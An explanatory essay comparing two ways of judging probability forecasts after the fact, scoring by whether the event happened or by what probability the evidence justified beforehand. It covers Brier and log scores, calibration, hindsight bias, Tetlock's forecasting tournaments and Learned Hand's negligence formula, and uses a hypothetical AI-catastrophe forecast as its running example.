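# Judging Forecasts: Whether the Event Happened, or What Probability Was Justified Beforehand

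## Two ways to judge a forecast after the fact

A probability forecast gives the chance that an event will happen, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow or a 5% chance that a certain bank fails within the year. Once the date has passed, one can judge the forecast by whether the event happened or by what probability the evidence supported when the forecast was made. The two methods can rank the same forecasters in opposite orders.

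Suppose that in 2027 two forecasters, Ana and Ben, estimate the probability that an AI system will cause at least a million deaths by the end of 2040. Ana says 2% and Ben says 20%. By 2041, no AI system has caused that many deaths.

A judge could compare Ana's and Ben's forecasts in two ways. The first is to check whether an AI system caused a million deaths by the deadline. None did, so Ana comes out ahead because she gave the event a lower probability than Ben, who gave it 20%. The second is to ask what probability the evidence available in 2027 supported. The absence of a catastrophe doesn't answer that question, because even if 20% was exactly right in 2027, there was an 80% chance of reaching 2041 without one, and Ana would then get the better score.

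In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a 1975 paper that a medical journal later reprinted, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003) asks who could disprove a claim that the chance of a thermonuclear war in the 1960s was zero, 7%, or 98.6%. The absence of a war rules out only an estimate of 100%.

*Outcome resolution* means settling a forecast question by whether the event happened, with a 1 for yes and a 0 for no. The *justified probability* is the probability that the evidence available at the time of the forecast supported. A *retrospective panel* is a group of people who meet after the deadline to decide what the justified probability was. Their *ruling* may be a single number (8%, say) or a range (5% to 15%). Under outcome resolution, Ana and Ben's question resolves to 0 because the event didn't happen in 2041. A retrospective panel could still rule that 15% was about right, which would put Ben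 much closer than Ana.

We can meaningfully ask how probable an event was even after we know how it turned out. The online essay *Retrospective forecasting* uses the example of the Confederacy's chance of winning the American Civil War, as judged on the eve of the Battle of Gettysburg in 1863. The estimate must rely only on facts that were available before the battle. This works even if the universe is fully deterministic, since nobody in June 1863 knew the state of the world well enough to work out the result.

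A probability depends on a view of how the world works as well as on facts. The essay would let the judge use today's best understanding of how the world works, and it treats limiting the judge to the ideas of the time as a minor variation on the same exercise. The difference may matter more for Ana and Ben. By 2041 people may have a far better theory of how AI systems go wrong, and a panel that used it could fault Ana or Ben for missing something that nobody knew in 2027. The later theory would help the panel find out how dangerous the period really was, but the panel should leave it out when judging the two forecasters.

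### Good judgment and good results

Decision analysts have long made a similar distinction between the quality of a decision and the quality of its outcome. *Good decision, bad outcome* (Kelman, 2022) explains it with a maxim from the Harvard economist Richard Zeckhauser, that good decisions sometimes have poor outcomes. If the forecast gives a 95% chance of rain, taking an umbrella is the right decision, even if the day stays dry and you carry it around for nothing. Someone who drives home very drunk has made a bad decision, even if he is lucky and gets home safely.

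Good or bad judgment can be followed by a good or bad result, so the result alone doesn't show whether the judgment was good. Mixed cases are fairly common. Zeckhauser and his wife made a reasonable decision to buy a flat in a building where flats seldom came up for sale, but the pandemic hit soon afterwards and prices collapsed. The Decision Education Foundation's *Defining Decision Quality* gives the opposite example of a person who saves nothing for years but can cover the first big unexpected bill, after a tree falls on the car, because an inheritance arrived the day before. Poker players call it "resulting" when someone judges a play by whether it won the hand. The term is pejorative, according to the National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026).

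The same scheme applies to forecasts. The outcome in 2041 is the same whether the evidence available in 2027 supported Ana's 2% or Ben's 20%. If it supported 2%, Ana judged well and also got the better result. If it supported 20%, Ben judged well but got the worse result, while Ana's forecast was ten times too low and she got lucky.

Results can still serve as evidence. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) hold that information that arrives only after a decision is irrelevant to the decision's quality, but they allow outcomes two indirect uses. The first is when the judge doesn't know what the decider knew. If all you know about a space shuttle launch is that it ended in an accident, it is reasonable to suspect at first that somebody decided badly. The second is when there is a run of similar cases. Someone who knows nothing about a deck of cards can learn the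 share of red ones by drawing from it. Neither use helps much in judging Ana and Ben, because their numbers are on record and there is only one outcome.

### Turning an outcome into a score

Once the outcome is known, it is recorded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and a scoring rule grades the forecast against it. The two most widely used rules are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and another site, Metaculus, uses the logarithmic score.

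The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome. If $p$ is the forecast probability and $y$ is 1 or 0, the score is $(p-y)^2$, and lower is better. A perfect forecast gets 0 and the worst possible one gets 1. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. It is never above zero, and closer to zero is better. (Many authors, Waghmare and Ziegel among them, flip the sign so that lower is better here too.) With natural logarithms, Ana and Ben do as follows:

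| | Ana (2%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score, no catastrophe | 0.0004 | 0.0400 |
| Brier score, catastrophe | 0.9604 | 0.6400 |
| Log score, no catastrophe | −0.020 | −0.223 |
| Log score, catastrophe | −3.912 | −1.609 |

The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* notes that answering 50% to every question always gives a Brier score of 0.25. In the 2041 without a catastrophe, Ana and Ben both do much better than that, and Ana leads Ben by about 0.04. If the catastrophe had happened, Ben would have led by 0.32, eight times as much. The log score is more lopsided, with Ana leading by 0.20 if there is no catastrophe and Ben leading by 2.30 if there is one. A forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens also gets an infinitely bad log score, whereas the Brier penalty stops at 1.

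Why square the gap? Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, had a practical worry. Forecasters who know how their employer will grade them may start to forecast for the grade. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, calls this "playing the system" and offers his score as a cure. (His version adds up the squared gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and comes out at exactly twice the figures above.)

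The cure works because the score is *proper*: a forecaster gets the best score she can expect by reporting what she believes. Suppose Ana believes that the probability is $q$ and wonders whether to report some other number $p$. With probability $q$ the event happens and she scores $(1-p)^2$. Otherwise she scores $p^2$. Her expected score is therefore

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = p^2 - 2pq + q$$
$$= (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

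The last term doesn't depend on her report, and the squared term is smallest, at zero, when $p=q$. Any other report worsens her expected score. Ben, who believes 20%, expects a score of 0.16 if he says so and about 0.19 if he copies Ana's 2%. The log score is also proper. Waghmare and Ziegel call a rule *strictly* proper if only the honest report achieves the best expected score, and both rules are strictly proper.

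Many sensible-looking scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, warns against using the absolute difference between forecast and outcome in place of the squared difference, since this favours extreme forecasts of 0 or 1. Under the absolute rule, Ben, who believes the probability is 20%, would expect an average penalty of 0.32 ($0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.2$) for reporting 20% and only 0.20 for reporting 0%. He would do best to say that the catastrophe was impossible, which he doesn't believe. Ana would do best to say the same, so the record would not show that they disagreed.

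A proper score gives Ben a reason to report his 20% honestly, but it doesn't show that the evidence supported 20%, because the $q$ in the algebra is whatever the forecaster happens to believe. Proper rules can also disagree about which forecaster is better when neither is exactly right, and Waghmare and Ziegel stress that this happens even with unlimited data. Imagine a great many questions like Ana and Ben's, on which the event happens one time in ten. Ana's 2% would average a Brier score of 0.096 against 0.100 for Ben's 20%, so Ana would win narrowly. On the log score, Ana would average −0.41 and Ben −0.36, so Ben would win. Somebody has to decide how heavily to penalize a confident miss, because the data can't be used to settle that.

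### Calibration

If one person has made many forecasts, a judge can also check whether she is *calibrated*, meaning that her stated probabilities match the frequencies, so that events to which she gives 10% happen about 10% of the time. The judge groups the forecasts by stated probability and counts how many in each group came true. Kolassa works through an invented set of 64. Of the 16 forecasts at 25%, three came true, or about 19%, which is fairly close. Of the 12 at 75%, nine came true, which is exactly right. The forecaster did worse at the extremes, where two of the eight events given 0% happened and one of the eight given 100% did not.

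The Brier score measures more than calibration. Kolassa splits it into a penalty for poor calibration, a credit for telling likely cases from unlikely ones, and a term for how hard the questions were. In his example the total is 0.199, and poor calibration accounts for only 0.012 of it.

Good calibration alone is easy to achieve. Brier's paper includes ten real rain forecasts, and it rained on three of those ten occasions. Someone who had said 30% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but wouldn't have helped anyone decide when to take an umbrella. Those forecasts would have scored 0.42 on Brier's 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 because they separated wet periods from dry ones fairly well.

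Checking calibration requires many forecasts. Ana and Ben have each made only one on this question, and the observed frequency for a single event can only be 0% or 100%. A judge could check how well calibrated each of them was on other questions, such as elections or product launches, but would then have to assume that skill at those questions carries over to forecasting catastrophes.

### Two ways for a judge to go wrong

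A retrospective panel doesn't need many forecasts, but its members know the outcome, which can distort their judgment in two ways.

*Hindsight bias* is the tendency to see an event as having been more predictable once its outcome is known. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, illustrate it with a voter who in August 2008 gives Barack Obama about a 60% chance of winning the presidency. After Obama wins in November, the same voter wrongly concludes that the chance in August was at least 80%. Fischhoff calls the underlying tendency "creeping determinism", in which what happened comes to seem more or less inevitable. On Ana and Ben's question, the bias would lower the panel's number, because after thirteen quiet years the quiet can seem to have been assured from the start.

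Roese and Vohs think hindsight is useful when people learn from it to make present and future choices, but risks error when they use it to grade someone who could not have had it. A doctor who sees a tumour plainly on a new X-ray should treat it, but would be wrong to testify that a colleague ought to have spotted it on an older X-ray that looks clean. In many countries, courts may likewise judge defendants only on what they could reasonably have known when they acted.

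*Outcome bias* is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the judge knows everything the decider knew. It can occur even when nobody is mistaken about the probability. Baron and Hershey distinguish it from hindsight bias by how the outcome affects the verdict. In hindsight bias, the outcome changes the judge's estimate of how likely it was, and that estimate changes the verdict. In outcome bias, the outcome affects the verdict directly, with the probability held fixed.

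Psychologists have found both effects in experiments, and a panel could show either or both. Suppose a panel member, sent back to 2027 with no knowledge of the future, would have put the risk at 15%. She shows hindsight bias if in 2041 she rules that it was 3% because nothing happened. She shows outcome bias if she correctly rules that it was 15% but still thinks Ana reasoned better than Ben because nothing happened. Publishing the ruling and scoring both forecasts against it by a fixed formula would deal with outcome bias, since no one would then be rating Ana's reasoning by feel. It would not correct hindsight bias, which would already have distorted the ruling.

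## The case for scoring forecasts on what happened

Supporters of outcome resolution would rather not need a panel. Whether an AI system caused a million deaths by the end of 2040 is a fact that doesn't depend on whether panel members dislike Ben or have always agreed with Ana. If forecasts are scored on that fact, neither the judges' politics nor anything they have learned since 2027 can affect the score.

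Outcome resolution also gives forecasters less reason to misstate their beliefs. Suppose Ben believes the risk is 20% but expects a sceptical panel to rule 5%. If his penalty is the squared gap between his forecast and the ruling, he expects a penalty of 0.0225 for saying 20% and none for saying 5%. If he gets a Brier score based on the outcome, he expects a penalty of 0.16 for saying 20% and 0.1825 for saying 5%, whatever the panel thinks. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviewed more than 25 schemes for rewarding honesty when nobody can check the answers. He ranks scoring against the truth above all of them wherever the truth is available, because honesty is then a *dominant* strategy, meaning that it is best whatever other people do. Under the other schemes, each person's reward depends on what others report, so respondents may collude.

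Lehmann adds the condition that the forecaster cares only about her expected score. A forecaster who dislikes risk might move her forecast towards 50%, because a forecast of exactly 50% gets the same Brier score whether or not the event happens.

### Luck

The standard answer to the objection that outcomes depend partly on luck is to check calibration across many forecasts. Friedman (2025) gives this answer in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, using the example of a general who gives himself a 70% chance of winning a battle and then loses. The general may have misjudged his chances or been unlucky. Over enough battles, good and bad luck should roughly cancel out, but a habit of exaggerating his chances won't.

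Friedman did this with 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, who made 63,130 probability judgments in surveys at four military colleges. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true 58% of the time. Nearly all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had made every judgment with less certainty. These were quick survey answers, many about present facts rather than the future, so they measure officials' intuitions and not the work their agencies produce.

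A panel probably could not have found this out. If Friedman had asked the officials' colleagues to judge how much confidence each answer deserved, they would presumably have been overconfident too. He also could not have safely assumed the result, because an earlier analysis he cites, of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, found *under*confidence. People can also work to reduce a bias once a count of outcomes has revealed it. In Friedman's experiment, two minutes of training significantly reduced the officials' overconfidence.

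### From rain to politics

Weather forecasters, for whom Brier devised his score, are among the easiest people to grade this way because they can make a forecast every day and learn the next day whether it rained. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, list meteorologists and racetrack handicappers among the few groups that have proven well calibrated.

Political experts had no such record. In a 2015 master class for the online magazine *Edge*, the psychologist Philip Tetlock recalled running small forecasting tournaments at Berkeley in the late 1980s, when his colleague Daniel Kahneman remarked that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the *New York Times*. Tetlock's main study of the question ran for almost 20 years because he had to wait to see what happened. *Expert Political Judgment* describes how each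 expert spread ten points over three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election.

Summarizing the research, Tetlock and Mellers say that experts struggle to beat simple trend extrapolation in stable periods and random guessing in turbulent ones. According to a summary by the investment research firm CXO Advisory, the best forecasters were "foxes", eclectic thinkers who tolerated counterarguments and hedged their forecasts, while the media preferred the more decisive and flamboyant "hedgehogs". Anyone who chose experts by how sure they sounded would therefore often have chosen worse forecasters.

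In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, launched a competition among five research teams to see whether people could get better at forecasting. According to Paal's *An assessment of methods to improve individual and institutional decision-making*, it ran for four years and collected over a million forecasts on 500 questions. A typical question was whether the president of Tunisia would flee into exile within six months. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project. They recruited thousands of volunteers and called the most accurate 2% superforecasters. They also taught forecasters to think in probabilities and put them in teams. An algorithm then combined the forecasts, giving more weight to people with good records and moving the result further from 50%.

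Tetlock, Lu and Mellers report in *False Dichotomy Alert* that the project's average Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of its rivals, which included the official control group, the competing research teams and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information. These results depended on outcome scores, without which the project couldn't have picked the top 2%, weighted forecasters by their records or found out whether the training worked.

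Norway's defence research establishment later held its own tournament, with 1,375 participants and 240 questions. The questions ran for 521 days on average, about four times as long as the American ones. Paal reports that a similar group of unusually good forecasters emerged, with standardized scores nearly the same as those of the American superforecasters' first forecasts, although the Norwegians had no training and didn't work in teams.

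### "I was almost right"

Tetlock also recorded how experts defended themselves when their forecasts proved wrong. CXO Advisory lists three of the defences he catalogued: the forecast was wrong only about timing, the event nearly happened, or the expert had bad luck. In a second 2011 paper, *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, Tetlock and Mellers describe another, "I made the right mistake", meaning that it was safer to overestimate an enemy than to underestimate him.

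Before the Cold War ended, American liberals feared that Ronald Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, and conservatives thought that the Soviet system would never change. According to Tetlock in *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, nobody expected reforms as radical as Mikhail Gorbachev's, yet almost everybody felt vindicated afterwards. Conservatives, for example, decided that American pressure had forced the change.

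In 2041, Ben could say that the world narrowly avoided catastrophe in 2034, or that the catastrophe is still coming and he was only wrong about the date. Under outcome resolution, neither claim affects his score, and his 20% is scored against a 0. A retrospective panel has to consider both claims, since how close the world came is evidence about how large the risk was. If Ben persuades the panel, his excuse becomes the official finding, and he gets a better score than Ana even though the catastrophe didn't happen. Ana has no reason to ask anyone to look into whether she was lucky. Tetlock and Mellers raise a similar worry that managers under pressure to show accuracy might adopt generous scoring rules that let them reclassify errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing".

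But these excuses are sometimes true. Tetlock and Mellers ask whether we should call an expert wrong if in 1988 he expected the Soviet Union to break up within ten years but not within five. It broke up in three, but he was still much closer than most of his colleagues. An unforeseeable shock can also make a sound analysis look foolish or a far-fetched theory look brilliant.

Outcome resolution deals reasonably well with most of these problems. Fixing the date in advance removes the argument about timing, and the expert of 1988 can get credit for his ten-year forecast if somebody asked him for one. Bad luck can explain one miss, but it probably doesn't explain misses on most of fifty questions. As for the "right mistake", a forecaster can give her honest probability and let the policymaker decide how much risk is too much. Dick Cheney reportedly thought that even a 1% chance of terrorists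 getting a nuclear weapon was intolerable, and an analyst could have accepted that view without raising her estimate above 1%.

Forecasts that change what happens are harder to score. Tetlock and Mellers mention the Y2K computer bug, where people still argue about whether the warnings were wrong or only looked wrong because they prompted repairs. If Ben's 20% frightened governments into making AI safe, he would get a poor Brier score because his forecast had helped prevent the catastrophe. We could instead ask him for the probability of catastrophe *if* governments did nothing, but once they had acted, nobody could observe what would have happened otherwise. Tetlock and Mellers report that supporters of outcome scoring still think rough measures with known limits are much better than none. That seems right for an intelligence agency with hundreds of forecasts to grade, but less persuasive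 for a single forecast that prevented the event it warned of.

### Questions that somebody can settle

Many forecasts are too vague to score. In their article on intelligence agencies, Tetlock and Mellers explain why this suits the people who make them. Critics blamed the agencies for failing to connect the dots before the attacks of September 11, 2001, and then for connecting too many when Iraq turned out to have no weapons of mass destruction. Analysts who expect to be blamed for either mistake have reason to write forecasts that can't be proved wrong. Tetlock and Mellers invent an example in which North Korea will "quite likely" continue as before, although a new leader makes a sharp change in either direction possible. The analyst who wrote it could claim to have foreseen an attack on Seoul, economic reform or no change.

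Tetlock and Mellers favour scoring forecasts on outcomes, but they oppose judging the agencies by a few famous failures, although that is also a way of judging by results. They want analysts to assign probabilities to many well-defined events in advance, and agencies to score all of those forecasts.

Manheim's *Systematizing Epistemics* similarly contrasts punditry with prediction. A pundit says that Chinese aggression will increase this year, then judges in December that he was right, whatever China did. Traders in a prediction market forecast whether anyone will die in a confrontation between countries in the South China Sea before the end of the year, which people can check. Manheim argues that somebody must be able to resolve a good question, so its author should state the deadline, the method of resolution and who has the final say. Forecasters should know the scoring rule beforehand,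 and it should be as simple as is practical and not reward gaming. The question should also be useful, which usually means wording it like similar questions elsewhere so that people can compare the answers.

But Manheim doesn't think rules can settle every case. He compares forecasting with accounting, where American standards rely on detailed rules and international ones rely more on broad principles that accountants apply with judgment. A question about the number of COVID-19 cases in early 2020 might end up measuring how quickly countries rolled out tests. Or a question might name a data source that shuts down, leaving an old figure on its website and a note directing readers to another source. He thinks the resolver should follow the question's intent when the wording is ambiguous, but not when it is clear.

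A commenter on the essay objected that people disagree about which wordings are clear. He had become less comfortable using the betting site Polymarket after what he saw as a change to the criteria for its US election market. He thought uncertainty about how a question will resolve can be worse than an occasional wrong answer, and Manheim conceded that it sometimes is.

Scoring forecasts on outcomes still requires judges. If a pandemic kills two million people in 2038 and the people who made the pathogen had help from a chatbot, somebody must decide whether "an AI system" caused the deaths. But that is a narrower job than deciding what the evidence supported in 2027, and on most questions nobody would dispute the answer. The question's author can also settle many of the hard cases before anyone knows whom the decision will favour.

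### Rewarding results or rewarding method

Organizations face the same choice when they decide whether to hold staff responsible for their results (*outcome accountability*) or for how they did the work (*process accountability*). Tetlock and Mellers note that the official standards for American intelligence analysts mostly concern process, such as describing sources properly and considering alternatives.

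There are good arguments for judging forecasts by the probability that was justified beforehand. It seems unfair to blame analysts for things they couldn't control, and analysts who fear blame may stick to the consensus. People also find ways to fake results. When the food company Heinz paid division managers bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services, at a cost to the firm. A manager of analysts could raise the office's accuracy by asking easier questions, such as whether it will rain in Phoenix on a summer day.

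Supporters of outcome accountability reply that people can also fake a good process. Procedures can become rituals, and analysts may spend their effort convincing their superiors that they are rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. Tetlock and Mellers add that supervisors already rate analysts on how well they follow procedure, so an agency could test whether good procedure helps by checking whether highly rated analysts make more accurate forecasts. Similarly, the most convincing test of a retrospective panel's rulings is how well calibrated they are.

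Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two approaches in the last year of the IARPA tournament. They randomly assigned forecasters to be judged on outcomes, on process, or on both equally. All of them first took the same 90-minute training course, and over ten months they could answer up to 137 questions. The outcome group received Brier scores. The process group received marks out of 100, half of them for habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters outside the contest, who rated the written reasoning without seeing the probability. The researchers told the process group that bad luck on a question wouldn't hurt their marks, which is much the same promise a retrospective panel makes to Ben.

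Averaging the forecasts within each group gave Brier scores of 0.28 for the outcome group, 0.30 for the mixed group and 0.33 for the process group, on Brier's 0-to-2 scale where lower is better. For individual forecasters, the gap between the outcome and process groups was small, and wasn't statistically significant when the researchers used absolute errors instead of squared ones. The two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones, which suggests that its members were learning from their results.

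Within every group, forecasters who said they had used the methods from the training were more accurate than the rest. Yet the process group, which had the most reason to use those methods, was the least accurate. Its members were more persuasive than the outcome group's, with readers changing their forecasts after 10.6% of the process group's comments and 8.2% of the outcome group's. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy, whichever group the comment came from.

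This is decent evidence that scoring people on results can help them forecast better, but weaker evidence about retrospective panels, because nobody in the experiment judged what probability the evidence supported. The process marks rewarded diligence and clear reasoning, and a panel that put a number on the justified probability might have given better feedback. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one version of process accountability. The tournament also suited learning from results, because forecasters in the outcome group got new scores about three times a month. Forecasting AI catastrophe involves a lot of chance and is politically charged. Chang's dissertation, *Accounting For The Situational Context Of Accountability* (2017), found that accountability generally didn't improve performance on tasks with either feature, and sometimes made it worse.

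### What the method needs

Outcome resolution works best with many questions that resolve soon and could plausibly go either way. IARPA chose its questions accordingly. Tetlock and colleagues explain that experts picked events with an estimated chance between 10% and 90%, and avoided questions that almost everyone would get right, such as whether a nuclear war would kill more than 100 million people tomorrow. They accept that, for sound statistical reasons, their methods should help less as events become rarer, but say nobody knows at what point the methods stop helping. Their critics point out that it might take centuries to learn which forecasters are well calibrated on the rarest events.

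Long-range forecasts are also a problem. The IARPA questions typically resolved within a few months, and Paal reports that in Tetlock's earlier study, experts' forecasts for more than five years ahead were close to random guesses. Ana and Ben's question won't resolve for about thirteen years unless the catastrophe happens first, so neither of them can learn much from the score in time to use it.

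The method also requires that someone still be there to score the forecasts, though they don't have to score every one. Lehmann points out that a proper score still rewards honesty if there is only some chance that anyone will compute it. Researchers could ask forecasters whether ten published studies would replicate, repeat just one, and still give everyone a reason to be honest about all ten. But this works only if the chance of being scored doesn't depend on the answer to the question. For example, if an adviser is asked whether his firm will go bankrupt this quarter, and the firm can pay him only if it survives, he does best to say that it can't go bankrupt.

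## The case for ruling on the probability that was justified

Ozzie Gooen, who builds forecasting tools, has proposed scoring forecasts against the later ruling of an expert panel instead of against what happened. By experts he means people known for accurate, well-calibrated estimates, who may not be the most respected names in the field. They would read all the earlier forecasts and discussion. To keep the cost down, they would adjust the crowd's combined forecast where it looked wrong and do little research of their own.

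He accepts that outcomes have advantages, since a panel's probabilities may be badly calibrated, while outcomes by definition reflect how often events actually happen. But he objects that scoring on outcomes gives forecasters almost no reason to study rare events.

### Work that almost never pays

In Gooen's thought experiment, forecasters are estimating a quantity that they all agree has a 99.99% chance of falling in a range where every value is equally likely. The other 0.01% is a tail at the top end, where the odds are complicated and nobody has worked them out. A forecaster could spend a month studying the tail, but 9,999 times out of 10,000 the quantity will land in the ordinary range and her work won't affect her score. If she is betting in a market, she may also have to tie up a lot of money for a long time. Yet the people who commissioned the forecast may care most about the tail,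 for example if the quantity is the number of deaths from a new technology.

When a yes-or-no question is scored by its outcome, a careful forecaster usually does worse than if she had just guessed. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 8 in 100,000. She works this out, while a rival guesses 4 in 100,000. If the event happens, her log score beats the rival's by 0.69. If it doesn't, she loses by 0.00004, because the rival gave the event a lower probability. She will lose in 12,499 cases out of 12,500. Because the log score is a proper scoring rule, she is still ahead on average, but only by about 0.000015.

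A sponsor could try to fix this by raising the reward for rare events. But if the sponsor paid only when the event happened, it would have to promise her $12.5 million for her month's work to earn $1,000 on average. Few sponsors could pay that much, and most forecasters would refuse to work for a 1 in 12,500 chance of being paid.

Suppose instead that a panel reads her analysis and rules that the probability was 8 in 100,000. The panel could give each forecast the average score it would earn if events of that kind happened 8 times in 100,000. Her lead over the rival would still be only 0.000015, but she would get it every time. The sponsor could then multiply the scores by enough to make the work worthwhile and know roughly how much it would pay. In Gooen's example, where everyone agrees about the ordinary range, all the differences in score would come from the tail, so the money would go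 to whoever understood the tail best.

Forecasters might also learn faster. If Ana only finds out in 2041 that no AI system caused a million deaths, she has no reason to change how she thinks about such risks. But if a panel rules that the justified probability was 15% and explains why, she learns that her 2% was too low and which evidence she underrated.

A panel can also rule on questions that no outcome will settle. The economist Robin Hanson proposed a system of government called *futarchy*, in which betting markets forecast the effects of rival policies and the government adopts the one with the best forecast. Most of those forecasts would be about policies that nobody adopted, so there would be no outcome to score them against. A panel could likewise rule on a warning that prevented the disaster it described, by asking how likely the disaster would have been if nobody had acted.

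One objection is that forecasters may not be able to tell a probability of 8 in 100,000 from one of 4 in 100,000. Those who learned calibration on a site where they answer in whole percentages have had no practice at it. Gooen replies that small probabilities aren't always hard to estimate. We can calculate the odds of winning a lottery exactly, and estimate fairly well the chance that someone will die next week and leave a report unfinished. For harder cases he would use a Fermi estimate, which breaks an unknown quantity into parts that are easier to guess and multiplies them together.

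Sceptics answer that extreme results usually come from something nobody thought to put in the model. Gooen suspects that most such surprises fall into a few types, such as a misread question or an outside shock, and that researchers could count how often each type occurs.

That seems more promising for unfinished reports than for a technology that has never had a major accident. Still, a panel doesn't need to be accurate to the last decimal place to be useful. If it can get within a factor of ten, it can tell a forecaster who said 1 in 100 from one who said 1 in 100,000, which a single quiet decade cannot. (A forecaster who knows better than the panel is a harder problem.)

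### What the chooser could have known

The difference between a good decision and a good outcome is also a reason to favour a panel. Suppose two factory managers each receive a test report giving a valve a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting before the next inspection. Both decide to wait, and one of the valves bursts. Giving that manager a worse grade would mean judging them on something neither manager could have known. The standard has to be what they could have known, not just what they did know, because otherwise a manager could escape blame by not reading the report.

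The same argument applies to forecasts because people use them to make choices. Suppose in 2027 a government is considering a safeguard that would certainly prevent an AI catastrophe and would cost 5% as much as the catastrophe. The safeguard is worth buying if the risk is above 5%, so the government should buy it on Ben's forecast but not on Ana's. The government needs to know whether the evidence supports a risk above 5%. If the evidence supports 15% but no catastrophe follows, Ana's better outcome score may lead the government to trust her next time.

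Supporters of outcome resolution can accept all of this and still say that a long record of results is the best way to find people who judge well. A panel looks more attractive when there is no such record.

### Paying for lucky gambles

Rewarding results can also encourage people to take bad risks. *Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes this problem in impact markets, a new way of funding charity. Investors pay for a charitable project at the start and receive certificates. If the project does good, philanthropists later buy the certificates and the investors make a profit. The certificates are worthless whether the project achieves nothing or does enormous harm, so investors lose no more on a very harmful project than on a harmless failure.

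A commenter on the post gives the example of a project that will probably do harm but has a 10% chance of turning out well, in which case its certificates will sell for $1 million. The certificates are therefore worth $100,000 today, even if every investor thinks the project is a bad idea. If the project does $1 million of harm in the other 90% of cases, the world can expect to lose $800,000 on balance. Traders who disapprove can't fix this by betting that the certificates are worth less than $100,000. They will lose money on average, because the price is a correct forecast of what the philanthropists will pay.

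One proposed remedy is for philanthropists to estimate what a project was worth in expectation when it began, and to pay no more than that even if it turned out better. Another commenter imagines that Bob starts a project with a 50% chance of saving one person's life and a 50% chance of killing two people, which is an average net loss of half a life. If philanthropists pay for results, Bob has a 50% chance of being paid for saving a life. Under the cap, he gets nothing even if he succeeds. To apply the cap, philanthropists have to judge afterwards what it was reasonable to expect beforehand, as a retrospective panel does.

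Many people may find this rule natural. In *Going Forward*, Denis, Dony and Matt, who were building one such market, thought most members of their community would find it obvious that nobody should earn a reward for a project that looked harmful at the outset. But they doubted that this would be enough. Some philanthropists will buy whatever results they like, and the price depends on whoever is willing to pay the most. Hindsight bias may lead even careful philanthropists to overestimate the original prospects of a project that succeeded.

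Other commenters suggested charging people for the harm they do. Bob could put down a deposit that he would lose if the project went badly, or buy insurance against the full cost of the harm. His insurer would have to charge for one death on average, while his successes would earn him only half a life's worth, so he would do better not to attempt the project. Paying for results therefore goes wrong when good results are rewarded and bad ones aren't charged for.

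Most forecasting tournaments penalize misses, as a Brier score does, so a forecaster can't profit from a reckless guess the way Bob's investors can. Public reputations work more like impact markets. A pundit who predicts a financial crash every year may become famous when one happens, and loses little in other years.

Charging for harm also fails when the harm is very large. Bob might be able to insure against two deaths, but no company or insurer could pay for hundreds of millions of deaths. Under a system that looks only at results, someone who runs a 10% risk of such a disaster can't pay if it happens and owes nothing if it doesn't. A panel could find that the risk was 10% and penalize him in the nine cases out of ten where the disaster doesn't happen, when he still has money to pay.

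### Negligence law

Courts have long had to decide how risky something was before it went wrong. In a negligence case, someone has been harmed and the court asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. American judges and legal scholars often describe reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand gave in a 1947 case about a sunken barge.

The barge, the *Anna C*, lay at a crowded pier in New York in January 1944 with a cargo of flour. A tug's crew checked the barge's mooring lines and moved off, and soon afterwards it broke loose along with five other barges. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in its hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had been ashore for 21 hours and nobody knew it was leaking, so it sank.

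Was the barge's owner partly to blame because nobody was aboard? Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the answer depends on the probability that the barge will break away ($P$), the size of the resulting loss ($L$), and the burden of taking adequate precautions ($B$). The owner is negligent if he skips a precaution when

$$B < P \times L.$$

Hand gave no figures, but suppose it costs $20 a day to keep someone aboard, the barge and its cargo are worth $50,000, and leaving the barge unattended adds 1 in 1,000 to the daily chance of losing them. The expected loss is then $50 a day, and an owner who won't spend $20 to avoid it is negligent. In a quiet harbour, where the added chance is only 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is $5 a day and the owner may leave the barge unattended. Hand noted that the danger is greater when a storm threatens or tugs are constantly moving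 barges about.

The formula doesn't include whether the barge sank, so the owner in the crowded harbour is careless even on days when nothing happens, and the owner in the quiet harbour isn't careless even if his barge sinks. The court also doesn't need an exact probability. With these figures, it only has to decide whether the added risk was more than 1 in 2,500, the point at which the expected loss equals $20. A retrospective panel that couldn't agree on a probability might still agree on whether the evidence put it above or below such a threshold.

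In the actual case, Hand held that the owner should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, and made the owner bear a third of the losses from the sinking. He said the barge must not become the man's prison, and he didn't decide whether anyone had to be aboard at night.

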